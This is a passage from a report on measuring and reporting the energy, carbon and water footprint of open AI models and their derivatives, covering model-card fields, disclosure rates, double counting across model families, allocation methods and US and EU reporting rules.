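None of these figures is simply wrong, but the highest is almost four times the lowest, so readers comparing two models need to know how each uploader got their number. Raza and colleagues included the label so that a program could give measured values more weight than estimates. But the label in their sample record would cause the program to treat a calculation from a data sheet as a meter reading.

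### Where an uploader can put the figure

Hugging Face's model cards have a field called `co2_eq_emissions`. Hugging Face's *Displaying carbon emissions for your model* gives its format, and the example fine-tune could fill it in like this:

```
co2_eq_emissions:
  emissions: 704
  source: "calculated from the GPU's rated power"
  training_type: "fine-tuning"
  geographical_location: "Virginia, USA"
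  hardware_used: "1 A100 GPU"
```

The emissions number is in grams. Uploaders can record the method in the `source` line, but this is free text, and they may give the emissions number alone. The suggested training types are pre-training and fine-tuning, neither of which fits a merge or a simple quantized copy. The calculation that Hugging Face recommends leaves out data-centre heating and cooling, which the 704-gram figure includes.

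The field has no entry for energy use, water use or training time. Without the energy figure, a reader can't adjust the carbon figure for a different grid, because 704 grams could mean 1.2 kWh from a dirty grid or 7 kWh from a clean one. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2023) proposed adding energy and training time. Three years later, Irani, a developer at the Green Web Foundation, was still asking for both, and for water use, in *AI model cards in carbon.txt and an AI Sustainability Directory*.

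CycloneDX has a section for environmental considerations. In version 1.6, the version before the current one, this section holds a list of energy entries and any custom properties the author adds, according to two programming references, *Class ModelCard_ModelCardConsiderations_EnvironmentalConsiderations* and AppThreat's *Class ModelCard_ModelCardConsiderations_EnergyConsumption*. Each entry covers one activity in the model's life, such as training, and can give the energy used, the CO2-equivalent, any carbon offsets and the energy provider. Water use would have to go in a custom property, which has the same naming problem as merge proportions.

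SPDX records energy but not emissions. An entry in version 3.0.1 has a quantity and a unit, and authors can make separate entries for training, fine-tuning and inference (running the finished model). SPDX's *EnergyConsumptionDescription* mistakenly gives 0.042 as the entry for 0.0042 kilowatt-hours, which is ten times too high.

It is also unclear what a derivative's author should enter as training energy. SPDX defines *trainingEnergyConsumption* as the energy used to train the model "that is being used in the AI system". For B, the medical fine-tune of A, one author might enter the energy originally used to train A, and another might leave the field blank.

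These fields may change. SPDX (2026) released a draft of version 3.1 for testing in January, and *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists the AI fields among those the new version updates.

| | Hugging Face | CycloneDX 1.6 | SPDX 3.0.1 | Raza and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carbon | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Water | No | Custom property | No | Yes |
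| Estimation method | Free text | Custom property | No | Yes |

As the G7's minimum elements don't cover energy or emissions, an AIBOM can meet them in full with all of these fields empty.

### How many models disclose anything?

Castaño and colleagues, then *Hugging Carbon*, then Irani counted uses of the `co2_eq_emissions` field across all of Hugging Face.

| Date | Models on the site | Models with the field | Share |
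|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 170,464 | 1,417 | 0.83% |
| August 2025 | 2,099,013 | 2,422 | 0.12% |
| Spring 2026 | 2.7 million | about 2,500 | 0.09% |

The number of models with a figure rose by about 1,100 in three years, while the site grew by 2.5 million models. The monthly share of new models with a figure was highest in October 2021, soon after reporting began, at 3.12 percent.

Reporting is more common among popular models. *Hugging Carbon* searched the cards, technical papers and code of 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads each. It found usable emissions figures for 292 of them (5.6 percent) and electricity use for only 15. More models had details that someone could use to make an estimate. The study found the type of GPU for 955 models, though the training time for only 179.

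The 5.6 percent isn't a disclosure rate for derivatives. *Hugging Carbon* focused on training, so it removed quantized copies before counting, and most of the remaining models weren't fine-tunes. The 292 models that disclose emissions do include some derivatives, such as Meta's CodeLlama models, which descend from Llama 2 and report 65 tonnes in total.

Some of the published figures are clearly wrong. *Hugging Carbon* rejected 46 of the 338 disclosures it started with. The page for one seven-billion-weight NVIDIA model listed emissions of 5,380 tonnes, nearly ten times the usual estimate for GPT-3, a model 25 times larger. The page no longer shows that figure. A text-moderation model's emissions were listed as 0.04 grams, about the amount produced by running a data-centre GPU for one second.

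Units are another source of error. In *The Hidden AI Race*, Agarwal and Chakraborti (2025) collected model cards from 2019 to June 2024 and had to remove endings such as "grams of CO2" and convert kilograms to grams to compare the figures. Irani found about 650 models whose figures didn't follow the documented format, although Hugging Face still displays them.

When a model's developer discloses no figure, outsiders can only estimate one. *Hugging Carbon* compared its estimates with the figures that developers had disclosed. After it dropped the most extreme results, 74 percent of the estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed value. It estimated emissions of 1,010 tonnes for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, while Meta reported 1,900.

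### An audit of ten models

Only one study, a small audit by Raza and colleagues, directly compares base models with derivatives. In March 2026, they checked the model cards of five base models and five derivatives for the information they propose recording.

| Information | Base models | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Energy | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Carbon | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
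| Water | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lineage | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Ten models are too few to establish a rate, though the contrast is striking. Even if the five derivatives were a random sample, finding no disclosures among them would be consistent with a true rate as high as 45 percent. They don't appear to be random, since Raza and colleagues don't explain how they chose them and all five come from the Llama 3 family. All five also name their parents, while nearly a third of popular text derivatives don't.

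The choice of derivatives matters too. Judging by their names, three of the five are quantized copies, and a fourth, NousResearch's Meta-Llama-3-8B, seems to be a re-upload of one of the base models in the audit. A re-upload involves no training, so it has almost no footprint of its own to report. That leaves one ordinary fine-tune, a version of Llama 3 that handles much longer texts.

The audit shows that a derivative can have a complete lineage but no environmental data, in which case a better record of its parent models wouldn't be enough to fill in the footprint. The audit also suggests that water use is missing from all model cards, including those of large laboratories that report carbon.

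### Why derivatives report so little

None of these studies asked uploaders why they leave the field empty, so every explanation is partly a guess. The best-supported explanation is that the usual way of publishing a model doesn't record the figure.

Castaño and colleagues found that about 1,293 of the 1,417 Hugging Face models with an emissions figure in 2023 came from AutoTrain, a Hugging Face service that trains a model for the user and automatically adds the emissions to the model card. The makers of the other 124 or so had reported emissions some other way. People mostly use AutoTrain to adapt existing models, so a majority of the disclosures at that time probably came from derivatives, whose makers may not have known they were disclosing anything.

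Developers who don't use AutoTrain have to report emissions by hand. Hugging Face's *CO2 Emissions and the 🤗 Hub* describes how CodeCarbon saves an emissions file on the user's computer, and the user can then copy the number for the final training run into the model card. That number omits any earlier failed runs. The site's form for editing cards doesn't cover every field, and Hugging Face only calls the card "a great place" for information about CO2. AutoTrain shows that automatic reporting works, but nobody seems to have tested whether a reminder at upload would work as well.

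Uploaders may also think their footprint is too small to mention, and some footprints are small. In 2023 the median reported figure was 4.69 grams, and the mean was 9.35 grams, about the emissions from charging a phone. Meta's figures imply about 390 tonnes for the original training of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3, more than 500,000 times as much as the four-hour fine-tune. *Hugging Carbon* leaves out adapters for image models because their training is negligible next to the rest. But it puts the average for popular fine-tunes at 8 tonnes, so uploaders who never do the calculation won't know whether their own footprint is small.

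Rented hardware is a good explanation for the missing water figures, because someone who rents a GPU by the hour usually can't find out how much water the data centre uses, as Raza and colleagues acknowledge. It is a much weaker explanation for missing energy figures, because the customer knows which GPU they rented and for how long, and the formula needs little else. However, default values for the other inputs may be too low. *Hugging Carbon* estimates that fine-tuning emits about 60 percent more carbon per calculation than training a model from scratch, and suggests that this is because fine-tuning more often runs on smaller, less efficient systems.

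The evidence is weakest on whether uploaders expect any benefit from reporting emissions. The OECD notes that Hugging Face lets users filter for models that report emissions, which makes those models somewhat more visible. No study has measured whether the filter brings them more downloads. Castaño and colleagues thought the low share of models reporting emissions might mean that people were unaware of the issue or didn't consider it important, but the share would be just as low if people cared and had never found the emissions field.

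## How can footprints be added up across a model family?

A family's footprint adds up correctly if each model reports only the energy used in its own last step, and anyone adding the reports counts each model once. Some comparisons also need a share of the base model's footprint, but there is no single right way to divide it.

### Counting A once

Suppose that training model A used 1,000,000 kWh, the medical fine-tune B used 200, the code fine-tune C 300, the merge D 2 and the quantized copy E 1. The table gives each model's incremental footprint, then the combined footprint of that model and all its ancestors.

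| Model | Own last step (kWh) | With all ancestors (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| B | 200 | 1,000,200 |
| C | 300 | 1,000,300 |
| D | 2 | 1,000,502 |
| E | 1 | 1,000,503 |
| **Sum** | **1,000,503** | **5,001,505** |

The family used 1,000,503 kWh. The right-hand column adds up to almost five times as much because every row includes A's training. That total is about what it would take to train five such models from scratch, so counting the family's energy this way hides what people saved by reusing A.

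D's own total is also easy to get wrong. Adding B's total to C's, plus 2 for the merge, gives 2,000,502, which includes A twice. The safe method is to follow the links and skip any model already counted, as a program does when it lists a package that two others need. For E, the steps are:

```
E    add 1            total          1
D    add 2            total          3
B    add 200          total        203
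A    add 1,000,000    total  1,000,203
C    add 300          total  1,000,503
A    already counted, skip
```

Skipping counted models also stops the program from looping forever if a card names its own model as the parent.

Some merges belong to two families, so a total for the whole hub should add up models rather than families. If every model reported its increment, that total wouldn't need lineage information. Lineage is needed to group models into families and to work out what a model inherited.

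Some developers already limit their footprint reports to their own work. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) covers only pre-training and validation, because unknown third parties can reuse and modify an open model.

Model cards should state whether an emissions figure covers one model or a whole family. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed accounting method for companies that use AI, cites the model card of Meta's Llama 3.3 for training emissions of 11,390 tonnes and 7.0 million GPU-hours. Together, these figures would imply 1.6 kg per GPU-hour, more than five times the rate for Llama 3. The 11,390 tonnes appears to be the total for the earlier Llama 3.1 family, whose largest model alone accounts for 8,930 tonnes. The proposal then uses the figure to set its default for a large commercial model.

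An increment should also include any unpublished steps since the last published model, because no other card will report them. Failed runs are a larger gap in reporting. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that found that final training runs make up less than half of developers' research computing.

### Ways to divide a base model's footprint

Increments are less useful for choosing between models. Suppose a hospital is comparing E with a small model trained from scratch using 5,000 kWh. E looks 5,000 times better if the hospital counts only E's increment, but that leaves out the training of A, without which E couldn't exist. Counting all of E's ancestors makes it look 200 times worse, even though A has already been trained whichever model the hospital chooses.

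Life-cycle assessment, the usual method for adding up a product's environmental impacts from raw materials to disposal, has two approaches. An attributional study assigns a product its share of existing emissions, while a consequential study estimates how a decision would change emissions. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol describes its product standard as attributional, but 2.-0 LCA consultants' *Comparison of the GHG protocol with the ISO 14040 series* finds the standard unclear enough to be read either way.

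An attributional study of E needs a rule for dividing A's footprint, based on a quantity called an allocation key. *Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment* (2021) gives the volume of data as a typical key for network equipment. PACT's methodology for product carbon footprints (2026) includes examples of division by mass and by economic value. Neither works well here, because model weights have no mass and most open models are free.

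The table divides A's 1,000,000 kWh in four other ways, with invented numbers for downloads and use.

| Method | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equally | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| By downloads | 600,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| By use | 700,000 | 200,000 | 80,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

Every row adds up to 1,000,000, so the choice doesn't affect the family total.

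Leaving everything with A resembles the way manufacturers treat recycled aluminium, counting the energy for reprocessing the metal but not the original smelter's emissions. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends this for distillation. The student's footprint includes the energy the teacher used to generate training examples, but the emissions from training the teacher stay in the teacher's footprint. The paper presents rewarding distillation as an advantage of this method. The comparison with metal is imperfect because scrap has finished its first life and can go into only one new product at a time, while A remains in use and anyone can copy it. A company could also publish its base model separately and advertise the fine-tune as almost carbon-free.

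Equal division assigns an abandoned experiment the same share of the footprint as a popular model. Chen and colleagues split each chain of models into thirds and found that models in the first third averaged 469,382 downloads, compared with 1,029 in the last third.

Downloads are a better guide, and hubs already count them. But one company may download a model once and serve millions of people, while an automated test may download it thousands of times. The result also depends on which records the calculation uses, because studies disagree widely about derivatives' share of downloads. Models at least two steps from an original, such as D and E, received 7 percent of downloads in *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

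Division by use seems fairest. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, give a formula for the footprint of one request, which in simplified form is:

```
footprint per request = energy to answer it
                      + share of making the hardware
                      + (experiments + training) / all requests in the model's lifetime
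```

Nobody knows how many requests an open model has handled, because people run copies on their own computers. This number matters a great deal. In one example, the footprint estimate for a seven-billion-weight model remained very sensitive to the number of requests until there had been at least tens of billions.

### Why shares don't stay fixed

Under equal division, each model's share shrinks whenever the family grows. A carries the full 1,000,000 kWh until B appears, and then each has 500,000. With five models, each has 200,000. If the family grew to 9,261 models, the size Chen and colleagues measured for the eight-billion-weight Llama 3, each share would be 108 kWh. E's footprint would fall from 200,001 to 109 kWh (ignoring its small inheritance from B, C and D), even though E itself hadn't changed. Anyone could shrink the shares faster by uploading copies.

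Fixing each share on the day of publication doesn't solve the problem. A would keep 1,000,000 kWh, B 500,000, C 333,333, D 250,000 and E 200,000. Those shares add up to 2,283,333 kWh, more than twice the energy used to train A.

It is therefore better to keep inherited shares off the model card. A hub could instead store the increments and links, then calculate a share on request and state the date and method. Corporate reporting shows the risk of letting everyone choose their own method. GHG Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting* (2023) argues that companies have so much freedom to set the boundaries of their emissions reports that each report is effectively bespoke.

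### Data and Impact Accounting

Data and Impact Accounting, by Raza and colleagues, is the most developed proposal for collecting these figures. It covers use after release as well as the training figures and lineage on each model card. The data on use would consist of energy per query on standard hardware, efficiency data that lets others estimate their own use, and voluntary usage totals from hubs and cloud companies.

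Software would fill in most of this. CodeCarbon and similar tools would record energy during training, and the MLPerf Inference benchmark could supply comparable figures for running the model. If a data centre's water use is unknown, the uploader could enter a regional default with an uncertainty range or mark it as unavailable. Raza and colleagues want major open models released by 2027 to carry such reports, and expect adoption in four phases.

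| Phase | Who acts | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Norms | Large open-source labs and conferences | Labs report on their main models, and conferences encourage authors to do the same |
| 2. Less effort | Makers of training software and cloud companies | Tools offer built-in tracking, and cloud job summaries include carbon and water |
| 3. Visibility | Model hubs | Dashboards show totals and trends for each family |
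| 4. Accountability | The wider community | Model pages carry non-binding badges, and developers set voluntary targets |

The proposal mostly fits the rule for avoiding double counting. Raza and colleagues ask anyone who adapts a model to name its base model and report "the incremental compute required". But their sample record has no field that marks a figure as incremental, and they give no rule for a merge whose parents share an ancestor. An extra line on the card could mark incremental figures, and the dashboard's software could handle shared ancestors.

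### Do derivatives outweigh their base model?

Raza and colleagues argue that a model's derivatives can together use more energy than the base model, even if each one takes little compute. Their example is the Llama 3 family, with 146 derivatives that each take between 1 and 500 GPU-hours. They conclude that together these take 0.5 to 3 times the 7.7 million GPU-hours of the original training.

The numbers don't support this. Even if all 146 fine-tunes took the full 500 GPU-hours, they would total 73,000 GPU-hours, or about 1 percent of the original training. Reaching half of the original would take 7,700 fine-tunes of that length, or at least 26,000 GPU-hours for each of the 146. Reaching three times the original would take 46,200 fine-tunes of 500 GPU-hours.

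The count of 146, which Raza and colleagues take from Laufer and colleagues, is much too low for the whole family. Chen and colleagues found 9,261 models in the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 family, and about 48 percent of them, or roughly 4,500, were fine-tunes or adapters. At 500 GPU-hours each, these would take 2.2 million GPU-hours, or 29 percent of the 7.7 million. The hub's records also omitted 31.5 percent of derivatives among popular text models. If the same share is missing here, the 29 percent rises to about 42 percent.

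However, the 7.7 million hours also include training the 70-billion-weight version. Judging by Meta's emissions figures, the smaller model took only about 1.3 million hours. Its fine-tunes could therefore have taken more time in total than its original training, but only if most of them took hundreds of hours each. If one in ten took 500 hours and the rest took 10, the total would be about 265,000 hours, a fifth of the smaller model's original training time.

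### An estimate for popular models

*Hugging Carbon* has the best available total for emissions from training open models. It started with 6,638 models that had at least 5,000 downloads, removed 1,411 mirrors, quantized copies and other duplicates, and estimated training emissions for the remaining 5,227. Removing duplicates avoids one kind of double counting, since a mirror's card often repeats the original's figures.

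This example shows roughly how the method works when a card gives the hardware and the amount of computing but not the hours. It uses an invented model with one billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens using A100 chips.

```
computing  =  6 × 1 billion × 1 trillion        =  6 × 10^21 operations
time       =  computing / speed actually reached =  about 15,300 GPU-hours
energy     =  time × 0.524 kW × 1.2              =  about 9,600 kWh
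carbon     =  energy × 0.445 kg per kWh          =  about 4,300 kg
```

The 0.524 kW figure covers the GPU and its share of an eight-GPU server. When model cards give less information, *Hugging Carbon* estimates emissions from patterns in the better-documented models. Among those models, ten times as much computing is associated with about seven times the emissions, and twice as many weights with about 2.7 times the emissions.

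| Available information | Share of estimated emissions | Assumed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, plus hours or computing | 33% | ±10% |
| Amount of computing | 60% | ±55% |
| Number of weights, or less | 7% | ±120% |

The total is about 60,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, give or take 24,000 (40 percent). That uncertainty is the average of the three in the table, weighted by emissions and rounded down from 45 percent. Averaging may overstate the uncertainty, because independent errors in thousands of estimates would partly cancel out, though an error that affects every estimate, such as a wrong assumption about how efficiently GPUs run, would not.

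Fine-tunes account for only about 4,000 of the 60,000 tonnes, or 7 percent. Among popular models, then, training from scratch still far outweighs fine-tuning.

The same data offer some support for Raza and colleagues. If 146 fine-tunes each emitted 8 tonnes, *Hugging Carbon*'s average for a popular fine-tune, they would emit 1,168 tonnes in total, about half of what Meta reported for training Llama 3. But 8 tonnes corresponds to roughly 27,000 GPU-hours at Llama 3's rate, far above the 500-hour limit in Raza and colleagues' example, and few derivatives are that popular or use that much compute.

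The 8-tonne average may also be too high. When only a model's size is known, *Hugging Carbon*'s formula gives an instruction-tuned model 37 percent of the emissions of a similar base model, but a 500-hour fine-tune of the smaller Llama 3 takes about 0.04 percent of its base's training time. One possible reason is that some developers repeat the base model's footprint on the fine-tuned model's card.

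This study leaves out most fine-tunes because they are too obscure. At Llama 3's rate of about 0.3 kg per GPU-hour, the 427,475 fine-tunes and adapters that Chen and colleagues counted would have emitted about 1,300 tonnes if they averaged 10 GPU-hours each, and 64,000 tonnes if they averaged 500. Derivatives could add only a little to the total, or they could emit as much as all the popular models together. That uncertainty is a better reason to collect reports than the example of the 146.

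### What a missing link does to a total

The effect of a wrong or missing link depends on where it is. In the table, A's family means A and every model that a program can trace back to A.

| Error | E with its recorded ancestors (kWh) | A's family (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,503 | 1,000,503 |
| E's card doesn't name D | 1 | 1,000,502 |
| B's card doesn't name A | 1,000,503 | 1,000,303 |
| Neither B's nor C's card names A | 503 | 1,000,000 |
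| E's card names an unrelated 2,000,000 kWh model instead of D | 2,000,001 | 1,000,502 |

A missing link hardly changes the family total, because nearly all of it comes from A's training, but it can make E's own total wrong by a factor of a million. Many missing links are therefore acceptable in a dashboard of family totals, but not when calculating the full footprint of one derivative.

Missing links cause much larger errors when the energy figures are missing too. If B's card gives neither a parent nor an energy figure, a researcher may assume that somebody trained B from scratch and estimate its energy use at 1,000,000 kWh instead of 200. The total for the family and B would then be 2,000,303 kWh, almost double the true amount. This could happen often, since many models that declare no parent do have one.

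Deletion causes the opposite error. If the laboratory removes A from the hub and the dashboard drops its entry, the family total falls to 503 kWh, even though the electricity has been used. This is another reason for a hub to keep a deleted model's card.

### Energy used after release

For popular models, use after release may add more to the footprint than training. *Green AI* (2025), a review of earlier research, concludes that running a model over its lifetime often takes more energy than training it. Fernandez and colleagues cite reports that running models takes 70 percent of the power Meta uses for AI and 60 percent of Google's. They add that for most research models, training takes more energy than use, and that these models would have to answer billions of requests before the two were equal.

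*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* allows a rough calculation for the five-model family. Its defaults for an efficient data centre work out to about 0.53 watt-hours per thousand tokens when three quarters of the tokens are input. Its example company spends $100,000 a year on AI and processes 17.6 billion tokens in that time.

| Model | Own last step | Tokens that take the same energy | Time for one such company to process them |
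|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 kWh | 1.9 trillion | About 108 years |
| B | 200 kWh | 380 million | About 8 days |
| E | 1 kWh | 1.9 million | About an hour |

The defaults are meant for large commercial models, so small ones would probably take longer to reach these points. Still, if a derivative is used regularly, running it soon takes far more energy than making it did. A record that covers only training would also miss the main environmental benefit of quantization. It would attribute 1 kWh to E but leave out any electricity saved by running E instead of D.

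Training's share of a user's footprint depends heavily on how many tokens the model is assumed to process in its lifetime. The same company example assumes 100 trillion, which puts training at 32 to 56 percent of emissions. With ten times as many tokens, the share would fall to about 5 to 11 percent. The proposal therefore recommends reporting training on a separate line.

Energy from use can also be counted twice, for example if a cloud company and the model's maker both report it. The simplest rule is to assign the energy of each request to the model that answered it. A request to E then counts towards E and not towards D or A. An adapter runs together with its base, so a request to it would count once, under the adapter.

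Hubs can't observe most of this use. Raza and colleagues suggest combining energy benchmarks with download counts and whatever providers volunteer. This could give a rough total, but it would have the same problems as dividing A's footprint by downloads. *Hugging Carbon* leaves use out, although it predicts that use will dominate AI's energy demand in the long run.

### Could developers game the reports?

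Uploaders have a reason to report low footprints, and nobody would audit their figures. Raza and colleagues acknowledge research showing that companies' voluntary environmental reports are often incomplete and framed to look good. They argue that imperfect reports are still better than none, because the aim is to find orders of magnitude and trends. They also expect that automatic tools and checks against the hardware and training time will make large understatements harder.

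A check based on training time catches careless errors, but someone who understates the training time will pass it. Large base models are easier to check because an outsider can estimate the computation used in training from the number of weights and training tokens. Since base models account for most of a typical family's training footprint, checking a few of them would do more to keep the total accurate than checking thousands of derivatives.

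### Would reporting reduce emissions?

Cheaper training can lead people to train more models, which economists call a rebound effect. Raza and colleagues use this to argue that efficiency alone won't reduce AI's footprint, though they concede that nobody has firmly established the effect for AI. It is also a problem for their own proposal, because increments make nearly every derivative's footprint look close to zero, which could encourage people to make more derivatives.

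Another objection is that competition rewards companies for using more computing, whatever they disclose. Raza and colleagues cite a study in which voluntary carbon disclosure programmes had little effect on emissions. They agree that transparency is not enough, but think it is needed for stronger measures such as limits on computing. They also expect some direct benefit, because developers who can see existing models and their footprints may decide not to build a new one.

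They estimate that this would cut redundant computing by 15 to 30 percent, or by 30 to 50 percent once reporting became a community norm. They have no measurements for either range. For the higher one, they cite conference checklists that led researchers to report more details of their experiments, but that isn't evidence that anyone would run fewer experiments. Even if the larger cut applied to all 146 Llama 3 derivatives, it would save at most 36,500 GPU-hours, about half a percent of what Meta used to train the originals.

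## Who could be required to report, and have such requirements worked?

The main US and EU rules don't require the maker of a typical open derivative to name its parent models or report its energy use. They cover companies that sell software and developers of large models, and they exempt most hobbyists and free releases. More companies have made SBOMs since governments began asking for them, but buyers still seldom receive them, and many companies make little use of the ones they have.

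### US purchasing rules

In May 2021 President Biden's Executive Order 14028 instructed the Department of Commerce to define the minimum contents of an SBOM, and the department published them that July. The order relied mostly on the government's power as a buyer of software.

In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, told agencies to collect signed statements from their software suppliers confirming that they followed certain secure development practices. The statements covered a company's general practices, unlike an attestation for a particular AI model. The White House approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

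OMB cancelled the requirement on 23 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) explains that agencies may still use the form and can each decide whether to ask for SBOMs.

Lipner writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the industry group SAFECode didn't find the statements especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements anyway. SAFECode's main concern was that the requirements covered only some of the recommended practices. The standard form lasted less than two years, which left little time to find out whether it made software safer.

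US rules for medical devices are stricter. Since 2023, federal law has required companies that seek approval for an internet-connected device to give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM that includes the device's open-source components.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to most software and connected hardware sold in the EU, whoever the buyer is. It excludes medical devices, which have their own rules. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. Most of their other duties, including producing an SBOM, begin on 11 December 2027.

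According to *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the SBOM must be in a common machine-readable format, cover at least the product's top-level dependencies and stay up to date. Manufacturers must give it to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it or show it to customers.

CISA's voluntary baseline covers every component, so it goes deeper than the EU minimum. For the photo editor, the EU minimum would include the image package but not the decompression package beneath it. The manufacturer would still have to deal with vulnerabilities in both packages, because that duty covers the whole product.

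The Act treats free software differently. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes non-binding guidance that the European Commission adopted in July 2026. An individual who gives away open-source software has no duties under the Act, and a donation link doesn't normally change that. A company or foundation that supports free software may count as a "steward", with lighter duties than a manufacturer. Software falls fully under the Act if its supplier charges for it or uses it to earn money from other services.

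By law, a manufacturer that builds free software into a product must check that software for security risks, even if the software's author has no duties. A hobbyist who wrote the code does not have to answer the manufacturer's questions.

It is less clear how this applies to model weights, because the Act defines open-source software by its source code, and weights aren't source code. The Commission may issue guidance on how the Act fits with the AI Act.

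### What have SBOM rules changed?

ENISA surveyed 334 organisations at the end of 2025, about two thirds of them with more than 250 employees. Some 43 percent said the Cyber Resilience Act had significantly accelerated their spending on SBOM tools, and another 29 percent said it had a moderate influence. Of the organisations surveyed, 78 percent had begun adopting SBOMs, though 44 percent were still running pilots or using them in a limited way. Only 9 percent had a mature, fully automated system.

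These figures probably overstate adoption in the wider economy, because companies that care about SBOMs were more likely to answer. More than 80 percent of respondents expected the Act to affect them directly. The survey also took place two years before the SBOM requirement begins, so it shows how companies are preparing rather than whether they comply.

The software company Sonatype surveyed more than 200 IT directors in the US and UK at businesses with over $50 million in revenue. According to BetaNews' *Supply chain worries drive adoption of SBOMs*, 76 percent of the companies had adopted SBOMs since the 2021 executive order. Sonatype sells tools for managing open-source components, so it has an interest in high adoption figures. Log4Shell, which came only seven months after the order, also gave companies a strong reason to find out what was in their software, and the survey can't separate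 the two causes.

When ENISA asked organisations how often they received an SBOM with commercial software, 39 percent answered "never", another 39 percent "rarely" and only 2 percent "always". The SBOMs they did receive often had too little detail.

| Depth of SBOM | Organisations that need it | Organisations that receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Main components and direct dependencies, with gaps declared | 36% | 29% |
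| Full depth | 24% | 14% |
| Full depth, with gaps declared | 27% | 12% |

About half the organisations surveyed need the full list of dependencies, which the EU won't require. Forty-five percent said that a quarter or less of their suppliers provided adequate SBOMs, and the most common complaint was incomplete lists. No before-and-after study shows that official rules have made SBOMs more accurate.

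Many organisations also make SBOMs that they don't fully use. In ENISA's survey, 44 percent reported a moderate gap between producing SBOMs and using them, 23 percent a significant gap, and only 7 percent no gap. ENISA concludes that organisations use SBOMs mainly for compliance and don't make full use of them for security.

The rules seem to have increased the number of SBOMs, but there is much weaker evidence that the SBOMs are good or that anyone reads them. Similarly, a rule for AI models could easily result in every model card having a number that nobody checks.

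### Energy under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a footprint report. It requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it and releases it under their own name, to keep technical documentation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text, which requires this documentation to include the computing used for training and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". Providers who don't know the energy figure may estimate it from the computing used.

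This falls well short of a public footprint. The required information doesn't include carbon or water, and providers show the documentation only to regulators who request it. Providers must also give some information to companies that build the model into their own products, but the minimum list for those companies doesn't include energy.

Providers of most open models don't even have to document the confidential figure. The Act exempts them from both kinds of documentation if the licence is free and open-source and the weights, architecture and instructions are public. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data.

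Under the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a licence doesn't qualify for the exemption if it bans commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires such permission above 700 million monthly users. A licence can include reasonable safety restrictions and still qualify. A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for the model, or offers it only on its own website alongside paid advertisements.

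Lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept the energy requirement and the open-source exemption. They postponed other parts, mainly the rules for high-risk systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

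### When does a fine-tuner become a provider?

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Even then, the new provider has to document only the modification, including any new training data, just as an incremental footprint counts only what the modification adds.

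The calculation for model A assumes that one kilowatt-hour powers as much computing as in *Hugging Carbon*'s worked example, where 6 × 10^21 operations took about 9,600 kWh.

```
A's original training        6.3 × 10^23 operations    1,000,000 kWh
one third of that            2.1 × 10^23 operations      333,000 kWh
B's fine-tuning              1.3 × 10^20 operations          200 kWh
```

B's maker would have to use more than 1,600 times as much energy to become a provider. For the eight-billion-weight Llama 3, the threshold of a third of the original training is about 430,000 GPU-hours, and a 500-GPU-hour fine-tune is about 0.1 percent of that. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and says it is looking ahead to larger ones.

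If B's maker can't find out or estimate how much computing A took, a fixed threshold applies. For a model without systemic risk, it is a third of 10^23 operations, or about 53,000 kWh at the same rate, which is about a sixth of the threshold based on A's real figure. A developer who keeps the amount of computing secret can therefore make others more likely to become providers by accident.

The test also seems to apply to each modification separately. If four people fine-tuned A one after another, each using 30 percent of the computing used to train A, together they would use 120 percent of that amount, but none of them would become a provider.

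The rules differ if the laboratory fine-tunes A itself. The Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model, even if the hub lists the results separately. A laboratory's energy figure could therefore cover several models on the hub, and a dashboard would have to avoid counting it more than once.

### Who would owe what for models A to E?

Suppose a company releases A, individuals make the other four models for free, and another company sells a desktop program with E built in. The table applies if A has no systemic risk and the Cyber Resilience Act treats weights as software.

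| | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
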